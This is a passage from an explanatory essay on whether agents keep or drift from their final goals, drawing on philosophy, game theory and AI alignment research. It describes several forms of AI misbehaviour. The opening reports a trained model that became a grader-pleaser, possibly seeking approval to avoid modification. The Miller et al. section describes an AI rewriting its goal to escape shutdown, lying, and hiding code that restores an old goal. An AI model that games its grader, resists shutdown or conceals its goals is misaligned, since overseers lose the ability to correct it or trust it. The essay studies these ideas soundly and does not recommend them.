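The late version's behaviour depended heavily on a belief that the researchers could change separately. In the notation above, they changed *P* and the model worked out a new action, which a stored habit would not have allowed. Training had apparently turned a system with a weak tendency of this kind into something much more like a planner with a separable goal, though unfortunately that goal was to please the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the model also came to side more with the grader against other authorities on matters such as whether to use double quotation marks, while its choices between two non-grader authorities changed little.

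The experiment can't show whether pleasing the grader was a final goal. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might want approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification, and that their measure doesn't distinguish between these motives. They also think the tendency to please graders can depend on context, so a model might think about graders in tasks that resemble its training and follow simpler habits in ordinary conversation. That would fit shard theory fairly well.

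Not every model develops the tendency. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it is weak evidence about o3, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a planner with this kind of goal.

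Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Variety in the training may be one such pressure. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however unlikely it was at the start.

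For example, suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks. If they all come from one environment, training can reinforce a habit suited to that environment 1,000 times, as often as it can reinforce a general strategy. If they are spread evenly across 100 environments, training can reinforce each local habit only 10 times, but it can still reinforce the general strategy 1,000 times.

This weakens Wei Dai's objection. If agents whose goals are mixed in with their heuristics do best in narrow, stable environments and lose that advantage as environments become more varied, then competition in a changing world should favour agents with general strategies. A general strategy for reaching a goal requires some representation of the goal. But the goal that emerges may not be one anybody intended. A commenter on *Physics of RL* also observed that arithmetic is useful in many environments without being a goal,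 so variety might improve an agent's general skills and leave its values as scattered as before.

### Agents that revise themselves

Even an agent with a separable goal can lose it while improving itself. Earlier work had shown that a perfectly rational agent is not harmed by being able to modify itself. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2021) found that this is no longer true when the agent's rationality is limited. It considered four imperfections: sometimes choosing a worse action than the best one available, starting with slightly wrong values, having an inaccurate model of the world, and discounting the future at the wrong rate. Only the harm from choosing worse actions could grow over time, and that growth could be exponential.

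Discounting helps show how a small imperfection can do so much damage. Suppose an agent overlooks any mistake that loses it less than 1 unit in today's terms, and values each period at 95 per cent of the one before. It may then accept a modification that will lose it almost 13 units in 50 periods' time, or almost 169 units in 100, because either loss is worth less than 1 unit today. An agent that overlooked equally small mistakes but couldn't modify itself would do less harm, because it would still have its old goal later and could choose better then.

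Patience has another advantage here, because an agent that barely discounts the future will notice a distant loss while it can still refuse the modification. Careful checking also helps, but it may restrict what the agent can become. Tomasik, following the AI researcher Mark Waser, suspects that the more freely a system can learn, the harder it is to prove that a change has left its goals intact. He also points out that agents under competitive pressure may sacrifice reliability to improve themselves quickly. Their overhead would then be small because they had stopped doing the work that kept their goals fixed.

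The exponential result is a worst case for an agent with small lapses. Real lapses might be harmless or cancel out. But selection could make them more harmful than random ones if modifications that weaken the old goal also tend to make an agent grow faster.

### Writing the goal down later

An agent that starts as a heuristic soup doesn't have to remain one. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how an agent can come to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Someone who dislikes lying, bullying and breaking promises may decide that these are all ways of harming people, and begin to oppose harm in general. Ngo compares this to science, where a simple theory replaces a list of separate observations. The agent then has a goal it can state and apply in situations that none of its old rules covered.

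The harness makers could do the same with their forty rules. One cousin suggests that the rules were all ways of giving every descendant a decent living, and another that they were ways of keeping the descendants near one another. In 1890 the two summaries lead to the same decision on almost every question, because the workshop employs everyone. By 1930 the good jobs are in other towns, and the summaries lead to opposite decisions. The family's decisions over those forty years might not show which summary it had been following, because there may have been no fact of the matter.

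Choosing between the summaries is drift only if the family's earlier values gave it no reason to choose as it did. The cousins might remember that their grandparents once turned down good money to stay together, and choose on that evidence. They might keep both aims, as the family in the original example did. Or the eldest might write down the version he likes. In that last case the family's goal has changed, but only once, and every later generation can keep to the written version. A lineage that drifts would change its goal in a similar way with each new set of heirs.

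It might happen more than once, though. Taylor argues that people who think longer about ethics notice more symmetries between the things they care about and adjust their values to match. She doubts that anyone can describe this as new information about a goal that never changed. A thoughtful heir might notice that the neighbours' children are much like the family's own, and start to care about them too. If the grandparents wanted their descendants to do well because hardship is bad for anyone, the heir has understood their goal better than they did, but if they wanted it because the descendants were theirs, she has replaced their goal with another.

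A scientist whose new theory contradicts an old observation can repeat the observation. A family can do something similar if it keeps a record of its past decisions, including those that are hard to explain, alongside the summary meant to explain them. Each generation could then test a proposed new summary against the original cases. This would expose an heir who wanted a family that had always looked after its cousins to care only about growth. It would help less with a question the grandparents never faced, where two summaries fit every recorded case and the heirs have to choose between them.

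## Can new circumstances force an agent to adopt new ends?

The philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks people often have little to go on when deciding what to value. In his 1997 book *Practical Induction*, he argued that we learn what matters in roughly the way we learn facts, by trying things and generalising from how they turn out. If he is right, an agent with fixed final goals misses out on this kind of learning, and in a changing world it may fall behind rivals that keep learning.

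Millgram gives an example from his own life in the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*. When he went into philosophy, he thought the point was to solve problems so that others could build on the solutions. He came to believe that no solution lasts, because other philosophers always take it apart. But he discovered from experience that solving problems and dismantling other people's solutions were both worthwhile, because he understood the problems better afterwards.

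A defender of fixed goals can reply that Millgram may have wanted to understand philosophical problems all along and had assumed that finding lasting solutions was the way to do it. His disappointment would then have corrected his belief about how to reach that goal. This reading is hard to rule out because he measures the reward by his improved understanding.

### Moving between niches

Millgram's *Practical reasoning for serial hyperspecializers* (2009) distinguishes weedy species, which move from one ecological niche to another, from specialised species, which are closely adapted to one. Humans are both, because they specialise by learning rather than through their bodies. Millgram calls them serial hyperspecializers, an idea he developed further in his book *The Great Endarkenment* (2015). A chemist may start organising factory floors, and niches themselves appear and disappear, as the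 trade in whale blubber for lighting houses did. Millgram says that people who change niches abandon the standards that guided them in the old one and adopt others.

A newcomer to a niche has to judge how things are going before she has any standards for it. Millgram thinks her feelings help. Boredom and frustration prompt her to try something else, while pleasure encourages her to continue. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Serial hyperspecializers, and how they think* (2010), he adds that these signals work even if the goals of different niches can't be measured on a common scale. A woman who makes car seats and sings in a choir may be unable to compare a good seam with a good performance of a Mass. If the workshop bores her and the choir doesn't, she can still decide to spend more time singing.

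The argument against fixed goals then goes roughly as follows:

1. People have to move into niches that nobody foresaw.
2. To do well in a niche, they need goals and standards that suit it.
3. Natural selection and upbringing can't have supplied those goals, because the niche didn't exist yet.
4. So people have to learn the goals from experience.
5. At least some of what they learn consists of new final goals, and not just new means to things they already wanted.
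6. So an agent whose final goals never change will do worse in new niches than one that learns new final goals.

A defender of fixed goals can accept the first four steps and deny the fifth. The harness makers' grandchildren had to learn what a good car seat was and which buyers mattered, and no one could have taught them this in 1890. But they could learn it all to keep the family fed and together.

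Millgram says that instrumentalism, the view that practical reasoning only finds ways to get what we already want, works for creatures about as simple as migrating birds. When winter approaches, the bird suddenly wants to fly south. The comparison seems unfair because the bird's urge is more like a heuristic than a final goal. A bird that wanted food and warmth, and could plan, would stay put in a mild winter. Natural selection can also equip an animal for a niche its ancestors never encountered. Robson's animals could choose well between unfamiliar food sources because they had inherited a liking for food.

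The sixth step is also doubtful, because someone may learn from experience what rewards him without learning what makes his lineage grow. A seat maker who discovers that he would rather keep bees has learned something in Millgram's sense, but his share of the seat trade will shrink. Still, ends that respond to experience are a stronger alternative to fixed goals than ends that drift at random. The hundred harness families with drifting heirs adapted only through bankruptcies. If people tend to enjoy what they do well, a hundred families with Millgram's signals could move towards work that suited them without most of them going bankrupt.

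### When a whole framework fails

Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, imagines a much harsher change of circumstances. He is arguing against the philosopher Michael Bratman, who thinks long-term policies about what counts as a reason help make someone the same person over time. His example is a Jewish philosophy professor in 1930s Germany whose policies are to take his old supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours when making decisions about his life, and to keep politics out of his career. Within a few years he can't hold an academic job, his supervisor tells him that times are bound to get better, and the outlandish rumours are about what happens to Jews after their arrest.

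Nobody can plan for a change they don't see coming, so Millgram expects people who face one to act for a while without any policy. He concludes that human lives normally come in segments, each with its own guidelines, and that plans and policies are at most half of what a theory of agency has to explain.

This is a strong argument against fixed policies but a weaker one against fixed ends. A professor who wanted to stay alive and protect his family had good reason to drop all three policies and leave. He would have needed a new end only if his academic post was all he wanted, because circumstances can make that goal impossible to achieve.

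Douglas (2018), in *Resisting the great endarkenment*, doubts that many people are serial hyperspecializers. Academics who want a permanent post usually have to build on their dissertation topic for another six years, and by then changing fields is hard. Coal miners have resisted suggestions that they retrain. Douglas admits that her evidence is partly anecdotal, since most statistics record changes of job, not specialism. She also notes that Millgram calls his own description "partial and idealized".

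If Douglas is right, lineages may usually enter new niches through their children. Most harness makers probably never became upholsterers, but some of their children did. The children had to acquire their ends whether or not the trade changed, so a family that wanted to keep its purpose had to teach it to them either way.

### An end that asks for other ends

Even when someone does acquire a new final goal, they may do so to achieve an older one. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, a revision of a 1994 article, describes a teenager called Kate who has no idea what to do with her life but wants a career. She decides to become a surgeon and in time pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal of settling on a career a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring other ends.

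Schmidtz argues that Kate's reason for choosing an end can differ from her later reason for pursuing it, so surgery can be more than a means even if she chose it in order to have a career. Someone might cultivate a love of writing because universities hire people who love to write, and still want to write after retiring. If Kate had become a surgeon only for prestige, she would lose her reason to continue when she stopped caring about prestige. But she achieved her teenage goal of choosing a career when she settled on surgery, and no longer having that goal doesn't make her less devoted to surgery.

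Schmidtz suggests that all such goals may belong to one overarching end, finding things to live for. An agent with this end could enter many niches and acquire new final goals in each without changing its deepest goal. It could therefore accept Millgram's fifth step and deny only the sixth.

However, Schmidtz takes the overarching end as given only in the first of his three models. In the second, survival is the given end, and people look for things to live for because doing so helps them survive. In the third, people come to want survival for the sake of the things they now live for, so it is no longer just a starting point. He compares the starting point to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind. Such a person has no fixed final goal, but her values haven't drifted in the sense used here, because her earlier goals gave her a reason for each change.

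Acquiring final goals in this way can make it harder to adapt later. If Kate's husband dies, she can't simply return to her old goal of finding someone to marry, because over the years she has become devoted to him in particular. Schmidtz thinks she may recover that goal, but only slowly. A surgeon whose speciality became obsolete might have similar trouble. The devotion that helped her do well in one niche would slow her move to the next, even though moving would serve her overarching end.

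### Whether the fixed goal is too thin

An agent can keep almost any goal forever if the goal is vague enough. Suppose a family's only final goal is that each generation should have something to live for. The heirs may become saddlers, gamblers, monks or slave traders and still meet that goal, as long as their work absorbs them. If the family's founders also cared about kindness, this goal would do nothing to protect it.

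Schmidtz says the need to find things to live for pushes Kate to choose but doesn't guide her choice the way her decision to become a surgeon later does. Similarly, he thinks a student who says she wants only to be happy still needs to find something to live for.

The overarching end still rules some things out. A man who values being high on drugs for its own sake will become less able to pursue anything, or to care about it, so he will have less to live for. Kate enjoys playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it can't give her the sense of competence that surgery does. Very easy ends also do badly, because part of having something to live for is having to work for it. So Schmidtz's agent, unlike an agent that judges each moment by its values at the time, wouldn't just give itself easy goals.

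The goal has some fixed content, but nearly all of its guidance depends on what the person applying it can come to care about. That may be enough for someone deciding how to live, but it is much less useful to people who hope that stable goals will protect what they value now. The goal forbids very few strategies, so *k*, the growth lost by refusing them, should be small. It still doesn't make a lineage competitive, because it gives nobody a reason to choose growth over, say, an absorbing life in a monastery.

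The family's original goal, that descendants should have a decent living and stay together, falls somewhere in between. It allows them to make car seats but still gives them a reason to refuse a merger that would put half the cousins out of work.

### Making a vague end specific

A goal like that needs more detail, because "a decent living" might mean a dry house and enough to eat in 1890 but a pension and school fees later. Henry Richardson argued in his 1994 book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* that people can reason about their ends, partly by making vague ones more specific. His earlier work *Rational Deliberation of Ends* says that to avoid doing this arbitrarily, a person should choose the specification that fits best with all their other ends, using a trained sense of the situation to notice which of those ends are at stake. If the cousins also want to stay together, for example,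 they have a reason not to count a well-paid job overseas as a decent living.

Richardson did not offer a formula for judging whether a specification of an end fits. In a review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Garver quotes Richardson's remark that practical reasoning "cannot be usefully formalized as having a 'logic' of its own". Two sensible people could therefore specify the same end differently without either making an obvious mistake.

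Specifying an end may not count as reasoning about final ends at all. Schmidtz denies that choosing a specific way to achieve an end amounts to deliberating about the end, just as someone can wonder whether to wear a maroon tie without wondering whether to wear a suit. His view favors the fixed-goal side because it makes specification another kind of instrumental flexibility.

Specification also has a safeguard that drift lacks. If every generation only narrows the end it inherits, whatever satisfies the latest version also satisfies the first. But narrowing can trap a lineage. A family that specifies "a decent living" as "a living from leather", and then as "a living from harness", has been faithful at each step but is in serious trouble when tractors replace horses. It can recover if it has kept the original wording and specifies it differently, though an heir who has come to value harness-making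 for its own sake may refuse.

### When a goal loses its object

An agent may have a precise goal and then learn that what the goal refers to does not exist. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the agent's model of what exists.

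An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own inputs, which it keeps receiving whatever it believes about physics. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want certain changes in the world. The signal is only a proxy for those changes, and an agent might learn to manipulate it.

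De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. Each model has a finite set of states. For every action *x*, a table *T*ˣ gives the chance of moving from one state to another, and a second table, *A*, gives the chance of each observation in each state. A translation φ gives the chance that each state of the new model corresponds to each state of the old one. The agent can then value a new state by the average utility of the old states that correspond to it. A second translation, which he writes φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones.

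A good pair of translations lets either model stand in for the other. To test this, the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts what an action will do there, and translates the prediction back. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the total mismatch is

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ),

plus the same two terms with the models' roles exchanged. *D* is the measure that Blume and Easley used for how far a trader's beliefs are from the truth, added up over all the states. The agent looks for the translations that make the total as small as possible.

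De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second cell to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It split the middle cell about evenly between the old second and third. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

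He calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and doesn't cover an agent that acquires new senses.

This method can also produce a tie between two translations. Suppose the agent believes the corridor has five cells and wants to reach the middle one, then learns that there are six. One translation treats new cell 3 as the old middle and splits new cell 4 evenly between the old middle and the old cell to its right. The mirror-image translation treats new cell 4 as the old middle and splits new cell 3 evenly between the old middle and the old cell to its left. Both have a mismatch of about 6.8, and they must be equal because the corridor is the same from either end.

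| Translation | Value of reaching cell 3 | Value of reaching cell 4 | Best plan from the left-hand end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 is the old middle | 1 | ½ | Two steps right |
| Cell 4 is the old middle | ½ | 1 | Three steps right |

A compromise that treats both cells alike fits worse, with a mismatch of about 7.3. In de Blanc's example, the agent could see when it reached the right-hand end, which helped determine the translation, but here it sees the same thing in cells 3 and 4.

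Something similar could happen to the harness makers. Suppose a DNA test shows that the founder was not the biological father of his eldest son. Until then, "descendants" had meant both his blood descendants and the descendants of the children he raised. Now these are different groups, and every past decision fits either meaning. The eldest son's grandchildren have a claim to jobs in the workshop only under the second meaning.

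### Reinterpretation or drift

An agent that reinterprets its goal seems to keep that goal when the old goal and the new facts together support the new reading over the alternatives. If the temperature-keeping agent finds a quantum description that picks out the same warm and cold rooms, it has kept its goal. If the harness makers decide that "descendants" really means "customers" because customers bring in more money, they have replaced their goal, since nothing they wanted before supported that reading.

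Ties between the best translations of the old goal are harder to classify, because that goal gives the agent a reason to choose one of them but no reason to prefer either. In Schmidtz's similar example, Kate may have to pick a career simply because waiting longer would be worse. Picking adds something the old goal didn't contain, but it doesn't go against that goal, so it seems wrong to call a single such choice drift.

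A series of such choices can still take an agent far from its original goal. Suppose two agents want to reach the middle of a five-cell corridor, which then turns out to be one cell longer, twenty times over. The agent that always counts from the left will end up aiming for cell 3 of 25, and the one that always counts from the right will aim for cell 23, though the middle is now cell 13. Both could have found the middle by translating the goal from their original model each time, rather than from their most recent translation.

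De Blanc suggests that programmers could specify a goal in one model and have it translated automatically into all the others before switching the agent on. This would stop the agent from choosing whichever reading of the goal suited it at the time, but only if the programmers had included the model that turned out to be right. A comment on *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* gives an example that designers might easily miss, in which an AI system that keeps learning concludes that what people mean by "human" mostly applies to certain artificial minds.

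Two lineages that end up with the same goal will do equally well with it, whether they got there by reinterpretation or by drift. Translating its goal is part of a fixed-goal agent's overhead. An agent that can't yet decide between two readings of its goal can still gather resources and defend itself, since these would help under either. So although de Blanc says an agent has to resolve the crisis before it can plan towards its goals, a crisis need not paralyse it while its rivals grow. It loses much only when it has to choose at once, or when neither reading gives it any use for resources.

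Competition can still favour one interpretation of a goal over another. Two groups of lineages might interpret the same founders' goal differently, with one interpretation permitting slightly more profitable strategies. The group that chose that interpretation would then gain on the other, as the savers gained on the spenders, even though both groups had been equally faithful to the founders.

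## Can a real change of values win where a change of strategy cannot?

Some rivals respond to what an agent wants as well as to what it does. Suppose a dealer could cheat the harness-making family out of $50 on a delivery of hides, and the family would have to spend $200 on lawyers to get it back. If the family wants only money, it won't sue, and the dealer can safely cheat. If he knows that the grandfather would sue out of fury, he will deliver the full load. The grandfather's temper then saves the family $50 without anyone going to court. A calmer family could threaten to sue, but the dealer would ignore the threat because he knows the family would lose $150 by suing.

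In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling described a buyer who wants a house for $16,000 but would pay up to $20,000. The seller knows this and won't believe him if he says $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now leave him worse off than not buying, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by restricting his own options, as long as the seller can see that he has done so.

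The economist Robert Frank thought emotions could serve the same purpose as the bet. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) argued that a blush may give away a lie, but people will trust someone they know blushes when lying. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, a review by Jason Collins (2012) of Frank's later book on the subject, explains that guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish cheats when they would not gain by it.

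Emotions may help where no bet is available. Prospect magazine retells Schelling's story of a kidnapper who would free his victim if he could trust her not to identify him. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime, so that each could report the other, but few victims have committed one. A victim who hasn't might still be freed if the kidnapper could see that her sense of honour was real.

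Collins doubts that emotions are as hard to fake as Frank needs them to be, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. Frank's account allows for some cheats. If everyone is honest, nobody checks, so cheats do well, but if nearly everyone cheats, the few honest people take the trouble to find one another and prosper. Collins also points out that people often behave well because they expect others to find out, which requires no special emotion.

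### Two seat makers

Suppose two workshops make identical car seats. If together they make *Q* seats a day, each seat sells for 12 − *Q*, and production is free. Each manager chooses how many seats to make without seeing the other's choice, but knows what the other manager wants. A manager who wants only profit and expects the rival to make *q* seats earns the most by making (12 − *q*)/2. Two such managers make 4 seats each.

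Now suppose one manager loves making seats and values each one at 3 more than its price. She makes (15 − *q*)/2 seats, and a rival who knows this makes fewer.

| Managers | Seats made | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want only profit | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| One loves seats, and the rival knows | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| One loves seats, but the rival doesn't know | 5.5 and 4 | 2.5 | 13.75 and 10 |

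A profit-seeker with the same workshop as the seat-lover can't get the same result by announcing that he will make 6 seats. If the rival believed him and made 3, the profit-seeker would do better to make 4.5 and earn 20.25. The rival can work this out, so it ignores the announcement.

Let *s* be the value that a manager puts on each seat beyond its price. If a profit-seeking rival doesn't know about it, her workshop earns

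16 − *s*²/4.

If the rival does know, it earns

16 + 4*s*/3 − 2*s*²/9.

An *s* of 0.1 therefore lowers profit by 0.0025 if the love of seats is hidden and raises profit by about 0.13 if it is visible. When it is visible, profit is highest at an *s* of 3, and above 6 profit is lower than with no love of seats.

The rival's owner can also hire a seat-lover. If the rival's manager has a value of *s*₂, an owner does best with a manager whose value is 3 − *s*₂/4, so both owners settle at 2.4. Each workshop then makes 4.8 seats and earns 11.52. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) derives a formula that gives the same result for owners who reward their managers for sales as well as profit. An owner who kept a plain profit-seeker would earn 10.24, while the rival earned 17.92. Both owners would therefore hire seat-lovers, though each would earn more if neither did.

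The most useful goal depends on the kind of competition. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms sell slightly different products and compete on price, owners want managers who are visibly less aggressive. The rival expects such a manager to keep her price high, so it raises its own, and both firms earn more than they would if both simply sought profit.

They also proved that owners' incentives for managers approach plain profit-seeking as the number of firms grows. With ten seat makers, the value the owners settle on falls from 2.4 to about 1.07. A lone seat-lover with an *s* of 5.4 could still earn her workshop 3.6 among nine profit-seekers, instead of about 1.19. But all nine rivals would have to know what she wanted and cut back, which becomes less likely as a market gets more crowded.

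### Which goals last when others can see them

In *What to Maximize If You Must* (2002), Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel proved that the seat makers' advantage also arises in almost every other game. Almost any kind of departure from wanting one's own material success, such as altruism, spite or overconfidence, helps a player to some degree if opponents can see it. As in the seat example, this is because a small departure does the player almost no direct harm but noticeably changes what opponents do. So if more successful players multiply, the population won't settle on players who want only material success.

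This counts against the idea that competition must end with agents that want only growth. If workshops grow by reinvesting their profits, the plain profit-seeker is such an agent, and it loses to a rival who likes making seats.

The result depends on how often players can see each other's goals. Heifetz and colleagues worked through an example nearly the same as the seat makers' game. With the figures used here, selection leads to a love of seats worth about 2.4 if players always see each other's goals, 1.26 if they see them in half their encounters, and 0.26 if they see them in a tenth. The love of seats disappears if they never see them.

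Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) allowed players to have any preferences. They found that if nobody can see anyone else's preferences, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the material game, where no player could gain materially by changing only their own action. Two workshops making 4 seats each are in such an equilibrium. If everyone can see everyone's preferences, a stable population must get the highest payoff that two players acting alike can get. For the seat makers, that means making 3 seats each and earning 18.

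The seat-lovers' contest might therefore not last if a wide enough range of preferences could arise. Suppose newcomers recognised one another, and made 3 seats each when they met but 4.8 against anyone else. They would earn 18 each when they met and lose nothing against others, so they would spread.

Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, describes a surprising result from that work. An equilibrium can become unstable if players very occasionally see an opponent's preferences perfectly, even when any player who changed action alone would do worse. Pardo showed that this doesn't happen when signals about opponents' preferences reveal almost nothing, however often players receive them.

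### Showing one value and acting on another

An agent would do better still if it could display a useful value without having it. Heifetz and colleagues added this possibility to their example by making players lose fitness in proportion to the square of the gap between their real and displayed values. With the seat makers' figures and a loss equal to the squared gap, players end up with a real love of seats of about 1.96 and display one of 2.45. If the loss is a tenth of that for any given gap, the real value falls to 0.74 and the displayed one rises to 2.58, so competition mostly changes what agents appear to want when faking is easy.

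Robin Hanson thinks people already work somewhat like this. In *More On Evolved Values*, he revised his 2021 prediction that our descendants would simply know that they want more descendants. He still thinks it makes sense for some part of an agent to know this. But he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who has to make a good impression and so wouldn't say that. He thinks people declare values mainly to show which allies they support and how they plan to work with them, so people in different coalitions need to declare different values. Hanson therefore expects evolved values to look less alien than he had predicted.

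On this account, much of the variety in publicly declared values is strategic. A lineage could preach thrift in one century and generosity in the next while wanting only descendants throughout. This would be hypocritical, but it would still be instrumental flexibility. Hanson adds that the more closely others can watch an agent's decisions, the less its declared values can differ from those it acts on. If rivals could read its mind, it might have to actually hold the values it declares.

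### The player who minds defeat less

Wei Dai devised a small game in which a player with a mild goal loses to a player with a fierce one, although both plan perfectly. At most one player can win. Each values its own win at 3 and mutual ruin at 0. The mild player values the other's win at 2, while the fierce player values it at 0.

The mild player moves first. She can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives her a 60 per cent chance of winning and otherwise ruins both. If she passes, the fierce player has the same options. If he passes too, each has an even chance of winning.

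On his turn, the fierce player would press the button, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to him and passing is worth 1.5. The mild player's own pass is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to her. Pressing the button herself is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so she surrenders.

She wouldn't surrender to a mild opponent like herself, who would pass because an even chance of winning is worth 2.5 to him. If she didn't know whether her opponent was mild or fierce, she would pass as long as she thought the chance of a fierce one was below about 38 per cent. The fierce player wins without touching the button because his opponent knows what he wants.

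If lineages grow by winning, selection favours fierceness in this game. When the players take turns to go first, a fierce player beats a mild one 80 per cent of the time and never loses to one. But the mild player has no reason to become fierce, because she would then press the button, which is worth 1.8 by her present values, instead of surrendering, which is worth 2. The seat makers' owners do have a reason to want a seat-loving manager, because they want profit and such a manager brings them more of it.

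Both players can lose everything, so the game lacks the fixed total that strategy-stealing requires. In the discussion, one participant replied that contests over resources mostly come close to a fixed total for people who care about the long run. Wei Dai answered that the mere possibility of a destructive war means the total is not fixed.

### An AI that rewrites its own goal

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, applied this reasoning to AI systems that can edit their own goals. They give three conditions that probably cover most cases in which such a system would want to change its goal: it expects the change to serve its present goal better, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of its goal. An AI far stronger than everyone else would have no reason to change its goal.

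In the paper's opening story, an AI that wants only paperclips realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. Its promise to look after them would be worthless, because the AI would break it once it was safe. So the AI rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and makes the new goal easy for them to read. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips, even when it later becomes strong enough to do so.

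Being able to rewrite itself can also put an agent at a disadvantage. Such an agent can cheat someone and then restore trust by visibly rewriting itself, so it has less to fear from a bad reputation, and others trust it less to begin with. People will also wonder why an agent that could make itself honest hasn't done so.

Visible honesty isn't always an advantage either. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they can't tell which it is, they will only raid the fields. An AI that can't lie will say so when the castle is strong, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, the honest AI loses 5 on average. An AI that everyone knows might lie loses only 2, because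 attackers can't rely on what it says.

A series of sensible changes in values can also end badly. Suppose a paperclip-maker and a thumbtack-maker form an alliance, and each proves its loyalty by adopting a goal that weights both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave them with 40 of each product, while giving in would yield 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under their shared goal, war scores 40 and giving in scores 150, so they give in. The former paperclip-maker now hates paperclips, even though each change looked like an improvement at the time.

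Miller and colleagues suggest that the AI could guard against this when it first changes its goal, by giving itself a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original goal. It would then have chosen war and kept its 40 paperclips. But allies will distrust any provision that makes a new goal easier to undo. They will also suspect the AI of hiding a program that restores its old goal later. The changed AI would worry about this too, and would use some of its resources to search its own code for such a program.

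The most extreme case is an environment where many AI systems compete, any that falls slightly behind dies, and they can't agree to limit the competition. Suppose an AI always gains resources by devoting a larger share of its utility function to influencing others, for example by caring about its allies. That share will then approach 100% in all the survivors. Miller and colleagues think an AI that originally loved paperclips would probably still give them some small weight. It might not make many, though. An AI whose goals all have diminishing returns would still make a few, but one without diminishing returns might put everything into whichever goal gave it the most utility.

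Much of this conclusion depends on assuming that the slightest disadvantage is fatal. In a less harsh environment, an AI that kept more of its original goal would fall behind gradually, like any agent whose goal forbids an advantageous strategy. The AIs might also agree to cap *p*. Visible goals would make the agreement easier to enforce, though an AI could still cheat by showing a secret change to only one neighbour.

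### Committing without a new goal

The seat-lover gains because her rival expects her to make 6 seats, and a contract might create the same expectation. Suppose a profit-seeking owner pays a bank 18 in advance, and the bank agrees to pay 3 for each seat the workshop makes. The owner then has the same incentives as the seat-lover. If the rival sees the contract and makes 3 seats, the workshop makes 6. The owner gets the 18 back from the bank, and sales bring in another 18.

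However, as Schelling recognised, the parties to a contract can agree to cancel it. Once the rival has settled on 3 seats, the owner and the bank would together gain 2.25 if the workshop cut its output from 6 seats to 4.5. A rival who expects this won't cut back. An owner who really loved seats would be harder to persuade. The same cut would raise her profit by 2.25, but she values the 1.5 lost seats at 4.5 for their own sake. The contract only moves money between the owner and the bank, but nobody else would gain the satisfaction she lost.

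So a real change of values can succeed where an ordinary contract fails, though a better contract may work as well. Schelling suggested making the same bet with many people, so that buying them all out would be too much trouble, or dealing with an institution whose reputation depends on never renegotiating. Whether such arrangements exist depends on the law and on who the parties are.

A family can also hire someone who loves seats without coming to love them itself. Schelling gives the example of a car insurer, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. The driver's own goals don't change. But a delegate impresses rivals only if her employers can't easily overrule her, which also makes it hard for them to stop her from acting against their interests. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*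 notes that economists had paid little attention to how these two problems interact. Over several generations, a manager whom nobody can dismiss may effectively take over the business, leaving the family with its old goal but without the business it needs to pursue it.

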